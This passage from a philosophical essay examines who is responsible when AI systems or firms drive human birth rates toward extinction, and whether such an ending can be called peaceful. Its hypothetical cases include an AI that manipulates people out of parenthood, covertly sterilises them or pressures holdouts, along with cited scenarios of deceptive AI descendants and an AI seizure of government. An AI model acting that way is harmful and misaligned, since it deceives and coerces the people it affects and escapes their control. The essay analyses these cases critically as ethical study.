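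Jason Hanna's Poisoner case has the same structure. An agent put lethal poison in a teapot this morning, and someone will drink from it this afternoon unless she warns him. If she says nothing, she allows her earlier act to kill him, though her silence is not itself a killing. Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm. Hanna and Ingmar Persson used such cases to challenge the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

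Our intuitions about Poisoner seem to conflict over whether keeping quiet is as bad as killing. If the poisoner has time either to warn her victim or to save two drowning strangers, it seems she should warn her victim. We would expect this if keeping quiet were as bad as killing, since she may not kill one person to save two. But suppose two people are going to drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by driving over someone trapped on the road. It seems she must not do this. If keeping quiet were as bad as killing, she would be choosing between killing one person and killing two, and she should kill one.

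Persson doubts that either intuition has a good justification. He finds it mysterious that what we are doing now should matter more than what we did this morning, and he thinks that special concern about one's own victims has an air of "moral self-indulgence". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Hanna worries that arguments for treating these cases as worse than allowing harm seem to make them as bad as doing harm, and the other way round.

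Charlotte Unruh (2021), in *Letting Climate Change*, proposes that letting oneself do harm is a kind of allowing, but that an agent has special obligations to people she has wronged or can foresee wronging. These obligations are strong enough to put her own victims ahead of strangers, but they don't permit her to run anyone over for their sake. Unruh thinks the obligations can hold even if the agent was blameless, as when she poisons someone because another person had put arsenic in a jar labelled sugar.

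The firm was also blameless at the launch. Suppose it has £10 million, enough either to help 1,000 of its customers who regret the lives they drifted into or to pay for fertility treatment for 2,000 strangers. On Unruh's account, it should help its customers, provided that what it did to them was a wrong of the relevant kind. But it must not secretly reprogram the companions to manipulate customers into parenthood, because that would be committing another wrong to undo the first.

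Unruh also describes an agent who can disable a button that she might later want to press to undo what she has done. A firm does something similar if it publishes its companion software for anyone to copy, since it then can't recall the product if it learns of harm. Unruh finds the moral status of such cases unclear. But if the firm would have had a duty to recall the product, it is hard to believe that it could avoid criticism by making a recall impossible in advance.

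Unruh argues that these cases, though they look contrived, are common when harm takes generations to arrive. For example, a government pays for coal-fired power stations, and fifty years later it could limit the damage but doesn't. All its members have changed, but it is the same institution that paid for the power stations, so it lets itself do harm. An interest group that had no part in the original decision merely allows harm if it now fails to press for action.

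A company can persist through changes of staff, as a government does, but an AI system may not. Suppose a developer replaces the model that ran the campaign in Persuasion. If the new model does nothing about the falling birth rate, it merely allows what its predecessor started, while the developer lets itself do harm.

The philosopher Henry Shue is less willing to treat carrying on as a kind of allowing. In a passage reproduced in *Shue on intergenerational climate responsibility and vulnerability* (2020), he argues that continuing to emit as usual inflicts danger on later generations, rather than merely failing to protect them, and that these people are "at our mercy" and can do nothing to us in return. This fits the firm's new sales well, but less obviously fits its silence towards old customers. Shue and Unruh are both concerned with people who will exist, such as a child who grows up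 in an emptying city because her parents were among the last to have children, not with people who are never conceived.

### The developer and the system

A developer may do nothing while its system talks people out of having children. In a similar case from Quinn, you are on a train to rescue people who are drowning, and you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to get there. Quinn thought that you kill the person on the track, even though you do not act, because the train's motion serves your purpose. He thought you would only have let the person die if you had let the train run for some unrelated reason and would not have minded another passenger stopping it.

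By this reasoning, a developer that leaves the climate system running in order to meet a carbon target shares in whatever the system does. A developer that leaves it running because its staff are too busy to turn it off, and would be glad if someone else did, only allows the result. But Quinn also held that allowing harm without justification can be as bad as doing it, so the second developer may be just as much to blame.

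Even if the system has no mind, it differs morally from a flood. If Kamm is right that machines can violate a person's moral status, a machine that manipulates Ana out of having children treats her in a way she is entitled not to be treated, whether or not it has any experiences. She would then have the same complaint against it as against a human manipulator.

Woollard thinks the responsibility of designers and users depends partly on conventions, and we rely on such conventions elsewhere. If a dog bites someone in a park, we usually hold the owner responsible and not the breeder, because owners have accepted the job of controlling their dogs. Nobody has settled whether the developer of a persuasive system is more like the owner or the breeder. If the convention were that operators vouch for everything their systems tell people, the arguments in Persuasion would in effect be the operator's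 own. If people expected only reasonable supervision, the operator's part would look more like allowing, unless the operator wanted the result.

### Sharing responsibility among several firms

Suppose that five firms sell companions, and that any three of them would be enough to push births below the replacement rate, so no single firm makes the difference. As the case of Sassan showed, the presence of a rival ready to do the same thing does not turn doing into allowing, but it is still unclear how much of the result to attribute to each firm.

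In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed that an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the agent's act decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to change their votes to make any one vote decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If no such changes could make an agent's act decisive, the agent has a degree of 0.

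If one of the five firms stopped selling, births would stay below replacement because the other four would continue. If two had already withdrawn, each of the remaining three would be decisive. So k is 2, and each firm's degree of responsibility is 1/3.

These degrees add up to five thirds, which is more than one, so they are not shares of a fixed total. That is an advantage over the pie model that Blomberg criticised, but the measure has one of the same faults. If ten firms were selling, seven others would have to withdraw before any one of them became decisive, so each firm's degree would be 1/8. With a hundred firms it would be 1/98. A firm could therefore reduce its responsibility by encouraging competitors to enter the market, even though this would not help its customers and might increase their number.

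The measure also ignores how much each firm contributes, except where this affects who could be decisive. Suppose one firm has 60% of all customers, four others have 10% each, and customers do not switch. Births fall below replacement if the firms that keep selling have at least half the customers between them. The large firm is decisive by itself, so its degree is 1. A small firm can never be decisive, because the outcome depends only on whether the large firm sells. Its degree is therefore 0, even though it has a tenth of the customers. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, instead measures the contribution of each person who pollutes a river by their share of the waste. By that measure, each small firm would have a tenth of the responsibility, which seems closer to the truth.

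The degree also depends on how we describe the outcome. Suppose none of a million couples has children, though 500 couples having them would have been enough to keep humanity going. Each couple's degree for the outcome "humanity dies out" is 1/500, because 499 others would have to change their minds before that couple's choice became decisive. But each couple's degree for "nobody has a child" is 1, because any couple could have prevented that outcome alone. In Persuasion, the system's degree is 1 on either description, because births would have continued without it.

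Chockler and Halpern defined degree of blame separately from degree of responsibility. An agent's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility it could have expected to have, given what it believed before acting. If one of the five firms thought there was a 10% chance that companions would have this effect, its degree of blame would be a tenth of its 1/3 degree of responsibility, or 1/30. This measure leaves out what else the firm could have done, what it would have given up by doing so, whether it had any right to sell the product, and what it wanted. Two firms with the same beliefs would have the same degree of blame even if only one hoped for extinction.

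### Six hundred years of chances to turn back

Suppose a firm sells companions for thirty years and then goes bankrupt. By then small families have become normal, and fertility stays at 1.0 children per woman, which is higher than South Korea's rate today. With replacement at 2.1, each generation is a little less than half the size of the one before. Falling from eight billion people to 1,000, a factor of eight million, takes log(8,000,000)/log(2.1), or about 21 generations. At thirty years per generation, that is more than 600 years.

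Any of those generations could reverse the decline by having more children. After ten generations, nearly five million people would remain. If women then began to have three children each, the population would return to eight billion in about 21 more generations. The firm may therefore seem to have only a small part in an extinction that so many later people could have prevented.

Chockler and Halpern's measure does not support that conclusion. The firm's degree of responsibility was low when there were five firms because some of them were redundant. No later generation is redundant, because any one of them could prevent extinction by turning back, so each has a degree of 1. The firm also has a degree of 1 if births would have recovered without its thirty years of sales.

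Time does reduce how much the firm could foresee. Suppose that each generation has a 95% chance of carrying on as before, whatever the previous ones did. The chance that 21 generations in a row do so is 0.95^21, or about 34%. If the chance for each generation is 90%, the figure falls to 11%. On either assumption, the firm could be fairly confident that it would halve the next generation, but not that it would end humanity. Its blame for extinction should therefore be lower, although even an 11% chance of ending humanity is an enormous risk to take for the sake of a product. The generations may also not be independent. People who grow up without siblings or cousins may find it harder to imagine a large family, in which case the chance of turning back would fall as the decline went on.

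If the climate system is still running, however, it can check the birth rate in every generation and start a new campaign whenever the population seems likely to recover, so its foresight need not weaken. Unruh holds that we can attribute a harm to someone's action if they intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it, however long the chain of events. On this view, extinction can still be attributed to the system even though it takes 600 years, during which the system has many opportunities to stop.

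The later generations' power to turn back is also less useful than it sounds. Unruh suggests that even a group like the "Millennials" might count as an agent that persists over time, which seems generous, since a generation cannot meet to decide anything. One couple in the fifteenth generation can have four children without affecting the result, whereas the firm's board could have stopped its sales in an afternoon.

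In the seven test cases, births eventually stop altogether, which leaves much less time for people to start having children again. About 45 years later, the last women born will be too old to have children without reproductive technology.

### Distant harm and everyday acts

A shaper might offer the more radical defence that everybody changes who is born and so everybody causes distant harm. D'Alessandro makes a related point about AI safety, noting that a safe system can't be one that never causes any harm, because every action influences many later events and some of them will be harmful.

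William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, used this to challenge the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If you drive to the supermarket for milk, you slightly delay other drivers, some of whom may conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, and so who is born. Everything that person does then follows partly from your trip. American motorists have three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in a thousand accidents involve deaths, so roughly one in a hundred of the motorists born because of such delays will be in a fatal accident. These motorists also affect who is born later, so the number of deaths grows with time.

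Your trip will probably prevent about as many deaths as it causes, but for most non-consequentialists this doesn't settle whether you may take it. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a pair of enchanted dice. You get a dollar for rolling them, but you save a life if you roll below the average and kill someone if you roll the average or above. Rolling seems wrong, because the chance of saving one person does not make up for the chance of killing another. Driving to the supermarket seems to be the same kind of gamble on a larger scale. Staying at home also affects what happens, but you seem merely to allow any harm that follows. It follows that you should do as little as possible for the rest of your life.

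MacAskill and Mogensen find this conclusion absurd. They think the most promising way to avoid it is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. If they are right, no one, including the founder of the companion firm, would have much freedom to pursue their own projects at humanity's expense.

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, gives a less demanding reply. She argues that if an act does not raise anyone's prior risk of suffering harm, doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it. In an example from her thesis, Dave will die young in 200 years if Cora drives to the supermarket today, and Eugen will die young if she stays at home. Cora cannot know this. Given what she knows, driving does not make anyone more likely to suffer harm, so she has no special reason to stay at home.

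The shaper may still deserve much of the blame. Before the campaign in Persuasion, a 25-year-old had very little chance of growing old in a world without successors. Once the system has a plan that it expects to succeed, that chance may be 80%, and the increase affects nearly every young person alive. In *Risky Killing*, Seth Lazar (2017) argues that killing an innocent person is worse, other things equal, if the killer took a greater risk of doing so, partly because this shows more disrespect for the victim. If something similar is true of other serious harms, a system that raises the risk to 80% acts worse than one that raises it to 5%, even if both in fact end births.

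The firm that launched in good faith is more like Cora. On the evidence it had at launch, its product did not make anyone more likely to suffer this loss. Its position changed when the data arrived, because every later sale foreseeably raised somebody's risk. Unruh also argues that people need permission to impose small risks on each other, since otherwise nobody could cook or drive. This permission would not cover a large risk of ending births.

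The climate system's campaign could be defended on the grounds that it lowers people's overall risk by protecting them from floods and heatwaves. But in a case from Unruh's thesis, Anna releases more toxic waste into a river while also cleaning the local air, so that each resident's overall risk stays the same. Unruh thinks the constraint against doing harm still gives Anna a reason not to do this, because she may not make people less safe in one respect and compensate them in another. Similarly, protection from floods would not cancel the risk of living without a future generation.

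How much the answer helps depends on a case that MacAskill and Mogensen take from Kamm. A community is considering buying an ambulance whose on-board AI will run over anyone in its way if necessary to save a larger number of patients. Everyone is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance would raise everyone's chance of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen think that using it would still be wrong. If Unruh counts the risk of being run over separately, as she does with the risk from Anna's river, she can agree with them, and the climate system's defence fails. If only the overall risk matters, the ambulance is acceptable, and a system that improved everyone's prospects while ending births would need no more justification than one that stood by.

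## Whether such an ending can be called peaceful

People who speak well of extinction through childlessness nearly always attach conditions to it. They use "peaceful", "graceful" and "voluntary" as shorthand for those conditions, but they don't all mean the same ones.

### Who calls it gentle

Shiller sets some of the strictest limits on how humanity could be replaced. He argues that the land, energy and raw materials now supporting people, who age, fall ill and treat one another badly, could support artificial beings with much better lives. He calls stepping aside "the good and decent thing" for our species to do, but does not say that it is a duty. His argument does not justify forcing replacement on living people, and he does not ask anyone to commit suicide or propose to stop anyone from having children. He would even accept keeping a token number of humans in small communities, for the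 sake of diversity.

*Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2017), includes "Descendants" among its possible futures with advanced AI. Every human is offered an adorable robotic child who learns from them, adopts their values and makes them feel proud and loved. The last people think they belong to the most fortunate generation ever. Although the scenario resembles Companions, births fall because of a global one-child policy. *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, Ariel Conn's (2017) summary of the book for the Future of Life Institute, keeps the phrase "graceful exit" but omits the policy.

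The policy affects whether the ending is peaceful, because somebody has to deal with couples who break it. Tegmark's sketch omits who would do this and what would happen to a woman pregnant for the second time. At one child per woman, humanity would take more than 900 years to die out, and the enforcement might have to last as long.

Tegmark adds that the policy may be unnecessary. If AI ended poverty and gave everyone a full life, birth rates might fall far enough without it, and they would fall faster if entertainment became so good that almost nobody bothered to have children. AI companions could have the same effect. A companion that adapts to one person and requires nothing in return could make other people seem like hard work, so fewer couples might stay together long enough to have a baby.

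The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2021) guesses that extinction would be less bad than the other realistic outcomes. He writes that it is "okay to cause human extinction by convincing everyone to not have children", and he wants the law to leave people free to do so. He considers only non-violent means, including a benefit only for people without children, which is Payment on a small scale. Unlike Shiller and Tegmark, he discusses a world with no successors. In a later paper (2022), he sets aside forced sterilisation by a virus and grants that childlessness on the scale needed for extinction might seem unrealistic.

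Advocates of AI succession think that AI should inherit the world from us, and the conditions they set are often about what the AI is like. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the symposium on a "worthy successor" described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition of such a successor as an entity with more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and therefore moral value than all of humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts him among the successionists who oppose human torment and destruction but remain open to replacement. The astronomer Martin Rees, in an interview for Faggella's series The Trajectory, thought we should step aside if the successors are conscious. An AI could meet all of these conditions even if it had replaced us by deception.

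Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. But he had said earlier in the interview that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable, because nobody can decide for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually build superintelligence, and the most intelligent beings will end up with the power. These statements are hard to reconcile, because people can welcome a succession that will happen whatever they decide, but their agreement doesn't cause it.

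Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes an essay whose author asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". This view is about the outcome, so it could be correct even if the method were mass murder.

### Five things "peaceful" could mean

Someone who calls an ending peaceful may mean that nobody was killed, that nobody used force or threats, that nobody deceived the people deciding whether to have children, that those people really consented, or that they could still reverse course. Force includes altering someone's body without permission. In the table, "yes" means that the description applies to the case.

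| Case | Nobody killed | No force or threat | No deception | Real consent | A way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterilant | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes | If the system is open about its aim | If the arguments are honest | Yes, for years |
| Companions | Yes | Yes | Depends on the design | Doubtful | If customers can leave |
| Payment | Yes | If people can live without the money | Yes | From those who sign | If they can cancel |
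| Price | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Not from couples who want a child | If the system sells |
| Withdrawal | Yes | Yes | Depends on what it promised | No | If others can reopen the services |
| Bystander | Yes | Yes | Yes | None needed | Yes |

All seven cases pass the first test, so passing it can't be what makes an ending peaceful. Sterilant kills nobody, but it makes people infertile without their agreement, and they can't undo it.

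Suppose the system had announced the substance a year in advance and put a free antidote in every pharmacy. It would still be interfering with people's bodies without permission, which is a serious wrong. But it would no longer be deceiving anyone, and a woman who wanted a child could take the antidote and have one. The substance kills nobody in either version, but in this one people know what is happening to them and can do something about it.

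Tegmark points out that deception is the hardest thing to rule out in his Descendants scenario. The robotic children might play along until the last humans had died happy, then do whatever they had wanted to do all along. He writes that, over the billions of years ahead, Descendants differs from outright conquest only in how the last human generations live and what they believe will happen after them. He compares any guarantee about the AIs' later behaviour to a will that no human will be left to enforce. The possibility of deception matters to consent because some people would agree to stop having children only on the understanding that their successors would carry on what they cared about. If the successors were lying, those people would not have consented to what actually happened.

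In Companions, the problem with consent is different. Ana agreed to every monthly payment but never agreed to give up having children, much as a smoker chooses each cigarette without choosing to become addicted.

The choice can also be reversed only for a limited time. The right to cancel in Payment is of little use to a woman of 50, who is probably too old to conceive. The population as a whole would need more than a few willing couples to recover. It would also need people who can deliver babies safely, and they may be hard to find if the last maternity ward closed twenty years ago.

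### Galtung's wider idea of violence

In the ordinary, narrow sense, violence means attacking or injuring people by physical force. None of the shapers does this, though Price comes closest. If a family moves into one of the system's empty houses, guards or police will eventually carry them out. Property rights are enforced this way everywhere, but an evicted family can usually look for another landlord.

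Even so, a method can be non-violent in the narrow sense without being peaceful. Someone who poisons a cup of tea is not violent in the way that a man with a hammer is, but nobody would call her methods peaceful. The Sterilant system is likewise non-violent in this sense but not peaceful.

The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung defined violence much more broadly in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969). He held that violence is present when influences on people keep what they achieve, physically or mentally, below what they could have achieved. The gap has to be avoidable. On his view, a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was probably not violence, because nobody could have prevented it, but a death from tuberculosis today is, because medicine exists to treat it. He called violence personal when a particular person causes the gap, and structural when the gap comes from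 the way a society distributes power and resources. Structural violence can occur without anyone intending it. Galtung called the absence of personal violence negative peace, and the absence of structural violence positive peace.

Price looks like structural violence in this sense. The houses exist and the couples want children, but a pattern of ownership keeps the couples out of the houses. Galtung's idea may also cover Companions and Payment, since he thought that rewards, like punishments, can hold people back. He mentioned the criticism that consumer society amply rewards people who consume without punishing those who don't.

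It is less clear that childlessness is a gap of the right kind. Galtung recognised that people disagree about which mental achievements matter, and tentatively suggested using consensus as the test. Nearly everyone values literacy, so he would count an avoidably low level of it as violence, but he would not say the same about a low level of Christianity. Parenthood may be more like literacy at the start of Persuasion, but it is more like Christianity halfway through, and by the end hardly anyone values it. By this test, the system's campaign would become less violent as it succeeded.

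The standard objection to Galtung is that his idea covers too much. The economist Kenneth Boulding complained in 1977 that Galtung likens poverty to a thug beating up a victim, when the processes that keep people poor are quite unlike those that make people violent. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued in 1986 that a wide definition lumps together problems that may need different remedies. Bystander suggests they have a point. If the AI system could have reversed the fall in births, and the fall left people short of what they could have achieved, then Galtung's definition counts it as violence even though nobody had done anything to anyone. The same definition could also count a shortage of piano teachers as violence if it kept musical children from developing their talent.

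So it seems better to keep the narrow meaning of "violence" and to stop treating its absence as proof that nobody did wrong. The couples in Price have a complaint about who may own all the houses, and they can make it without proving that anyone was violent. The system doesn't answer that complaint by pointing out that nobody was hurt.

### The people who refuse

In the seven cases, everyone eventually stops having children because the cases were set up that way. A real shaper would meet people who rejected the argument and refused the companion and the money. David Shapiro, who once believed in replacement, doubts in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) that even a sizeable minority would go along with Faggella's idea.

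Suppose a shaper persuades everyone except one million people, who live in close religious communities and go on having 4.2 children per woman. Replacement is 2.1, so they double every generation. After ten generations, or 300 years, they number 1,000,000 × 2^10, or 1.024 billion, and everyone who accepted the shaper's offer has been dead for about two centuries. Even if only 10,000 people had refused, their descendants would pass a billion in 17 generations. Incentives mild enough to leave such a group alone would therefore change whose descendants make up humanity rather than end it.

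To end humanity completely, the shaper would have to pressure the people who had refused. In Payment, the system could begin by doubling its offer, and some of them would accept. Others would refuse any sum, so the system would have to make refusing harder on them. It might buy the fields around their villages, or get the nearest hospital to stop treating their children. The system could then no longer be said to avoid threats, and any consent it obtained would mean little.

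Those who refuse might also fight. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which two AI systems announce that they are the new government. A minority of humans accepts this, and a large part of humanity dies in the war between them and the rest. The survivors then lead pleasant, entertaining lives, and many fall in love with AI systems whose purpose is to placate them. The story is about political power rather than births, and the AI systems later kill the survivors as well. But someone who saw only the pleasant years might well think that humanity was ending peacefully, despite the war that came before.

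Refusers are a difficulty for all of the shapers' methods except sterilant, which the system uses without anyone's consent. This is a problem for anyone who wants an extinction to be both complete and voluntary.

This is especially awkward for Shiller, who wants the planet's resources to go to artificial beings but would tolerate a token number of humans and doesn't want to bar anyone from having children. A community of a million people that doubled every generation would not stay token, because in 300 years it would number a billion and need far more land. Shiller could limit births, which would mean giving up one of his conditions, or accept that replacement would remain partial. The second option fits his paper better, since the paper is about what it would be good for us to do. But then humanity would not become extinct unless everybody, in every generation, agreed with him.

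### Do large families stay large?

All this assumes that the million would keep doubling, and some groups do grow at about that rate. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College estimates that the Amish, a Christian community in North America that restricts its use of technology, grew from about 178,000 people in 2000 to about 400,000 in 2024. Few outsiders join, and the community grows because families are large and most children stay when they grow up.

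The link is weaker in the general population. In modern Western countries, research by the demographer Michael Murphy and others has mostly found correlations of around 0.1 to 0.2 between the number of children people have and the number their parents had. Even a weak link can matter over a long period, because people from large families make up a growing share of each generation. Jason Collins and Lionel Page drew that conclusion in 2019 in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*.

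Samuel Arenberg and colleagues replied to this argument in 2022, in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. The children of large families may have more children than their neighbours and still have too few to replace themselves. If a woman with six siblings has two children while everyone around her has one, family size has persisted in a sense, but the population is still shrinking. The Hutterites, another religious farming community in North America, averaged more than ten children per woman in the mid-twentieth century, and that average has since fallen to about half or less. Their population is still growing, but their fertility might halve again.

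The shaper's best reply is that it doesn't need to pressure the people who refuse, because it can wait for their grandchildren to leave the group. Suppose the million keep having 4.2 children per woman, but some of the children leave, join the wider society and have no children themselves. The group grows as long as more than half of them stay. If 60% stay, each generation is 1.2 times the size of the one before, and the group needs 38 generations, or more than 1,100 years, to reach a billion. If only 45% stay, the group shrinks by a tenth each generation, but it would still take about 131 generations, or nearly 4,000 years, to fall from a million people to one.

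The reply is fair for adults. A 25-year-old who leaves her village and prefers the city with its AI companions has as much say as Ana had. But groups like these hold on to their children partly by controlling what comes into the home. If the shaper respects that control, it has to rely on enough children leaving on their own. If it gets around that control, for instance by putting a companion on a school tablet, it is influencing twelve-year-olds against their parents' wishes and can't call the result consent.

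Tempting people away from village life may also get harder over time. The young people most drawn to life outside leave first, so the next generation will be the children of those who stayed. If a liking for village life runs in families, through upbringing or otherwise, each generation will be less willing to leave than the last. But it may not run in families strongly enough for that, and nobody can say how a group would respond to products that don't exist yet.

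### What the word describes

A man who dies asleep and without pain dies peacefully, even if his nephew doubled his dose of medicine. The word "peacefully" describes how the death went for him, and leaves open whether the nephew is innocent and whether it would have been better for the man to live. The same is true when people call the end of a species peaceful.

In Sterilant, the last people have comfortable lives and nobody dies early. "Bloodless" would describe this ending better than "peaceful", since it doesn't suggest that anyone agreed to it.

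Persuasion and Payment have the best claim to a peaceful method. If the climate system declares its aim and argues honestly, or if the couples in Payment can live decently without the money, the shaper has dealt peacefully with the people who agreed. Their agreement does not make the outcome good. As D'Alessandro's comparison with suicide suggests, people can choose something terrible, and anyone who thinks an empty world would be a tragedy can still accept that every agreement was voluntary. Finneron-Burns comes closest to judging the ending by its method alone, since she sees nothing wrong with an extinction that is wholly voluntary and burdens nobody, but it would have to be voluntary for the million as well.

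The firm in Companions can say that it forced nobody, but not that its customers chose extinction, and perhaps not even that they chose childlessness. In Price, the ending can be called lawful and orderly, but it was voluntary only for the owners who sold, not for the couples who gave up on a family. The operator in Withdrawal used no force, but the parents who relied on it had no say. If it had promised that the services would be permanent, it would have broken its word even though it closed them quietly.

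In Bystander, "peaceful" can describe the decline but not the AI system's method, because the system uses none. Although the system is entirely peaceful, a couple who had asked it for help having a child would still want to know why it didn't help.
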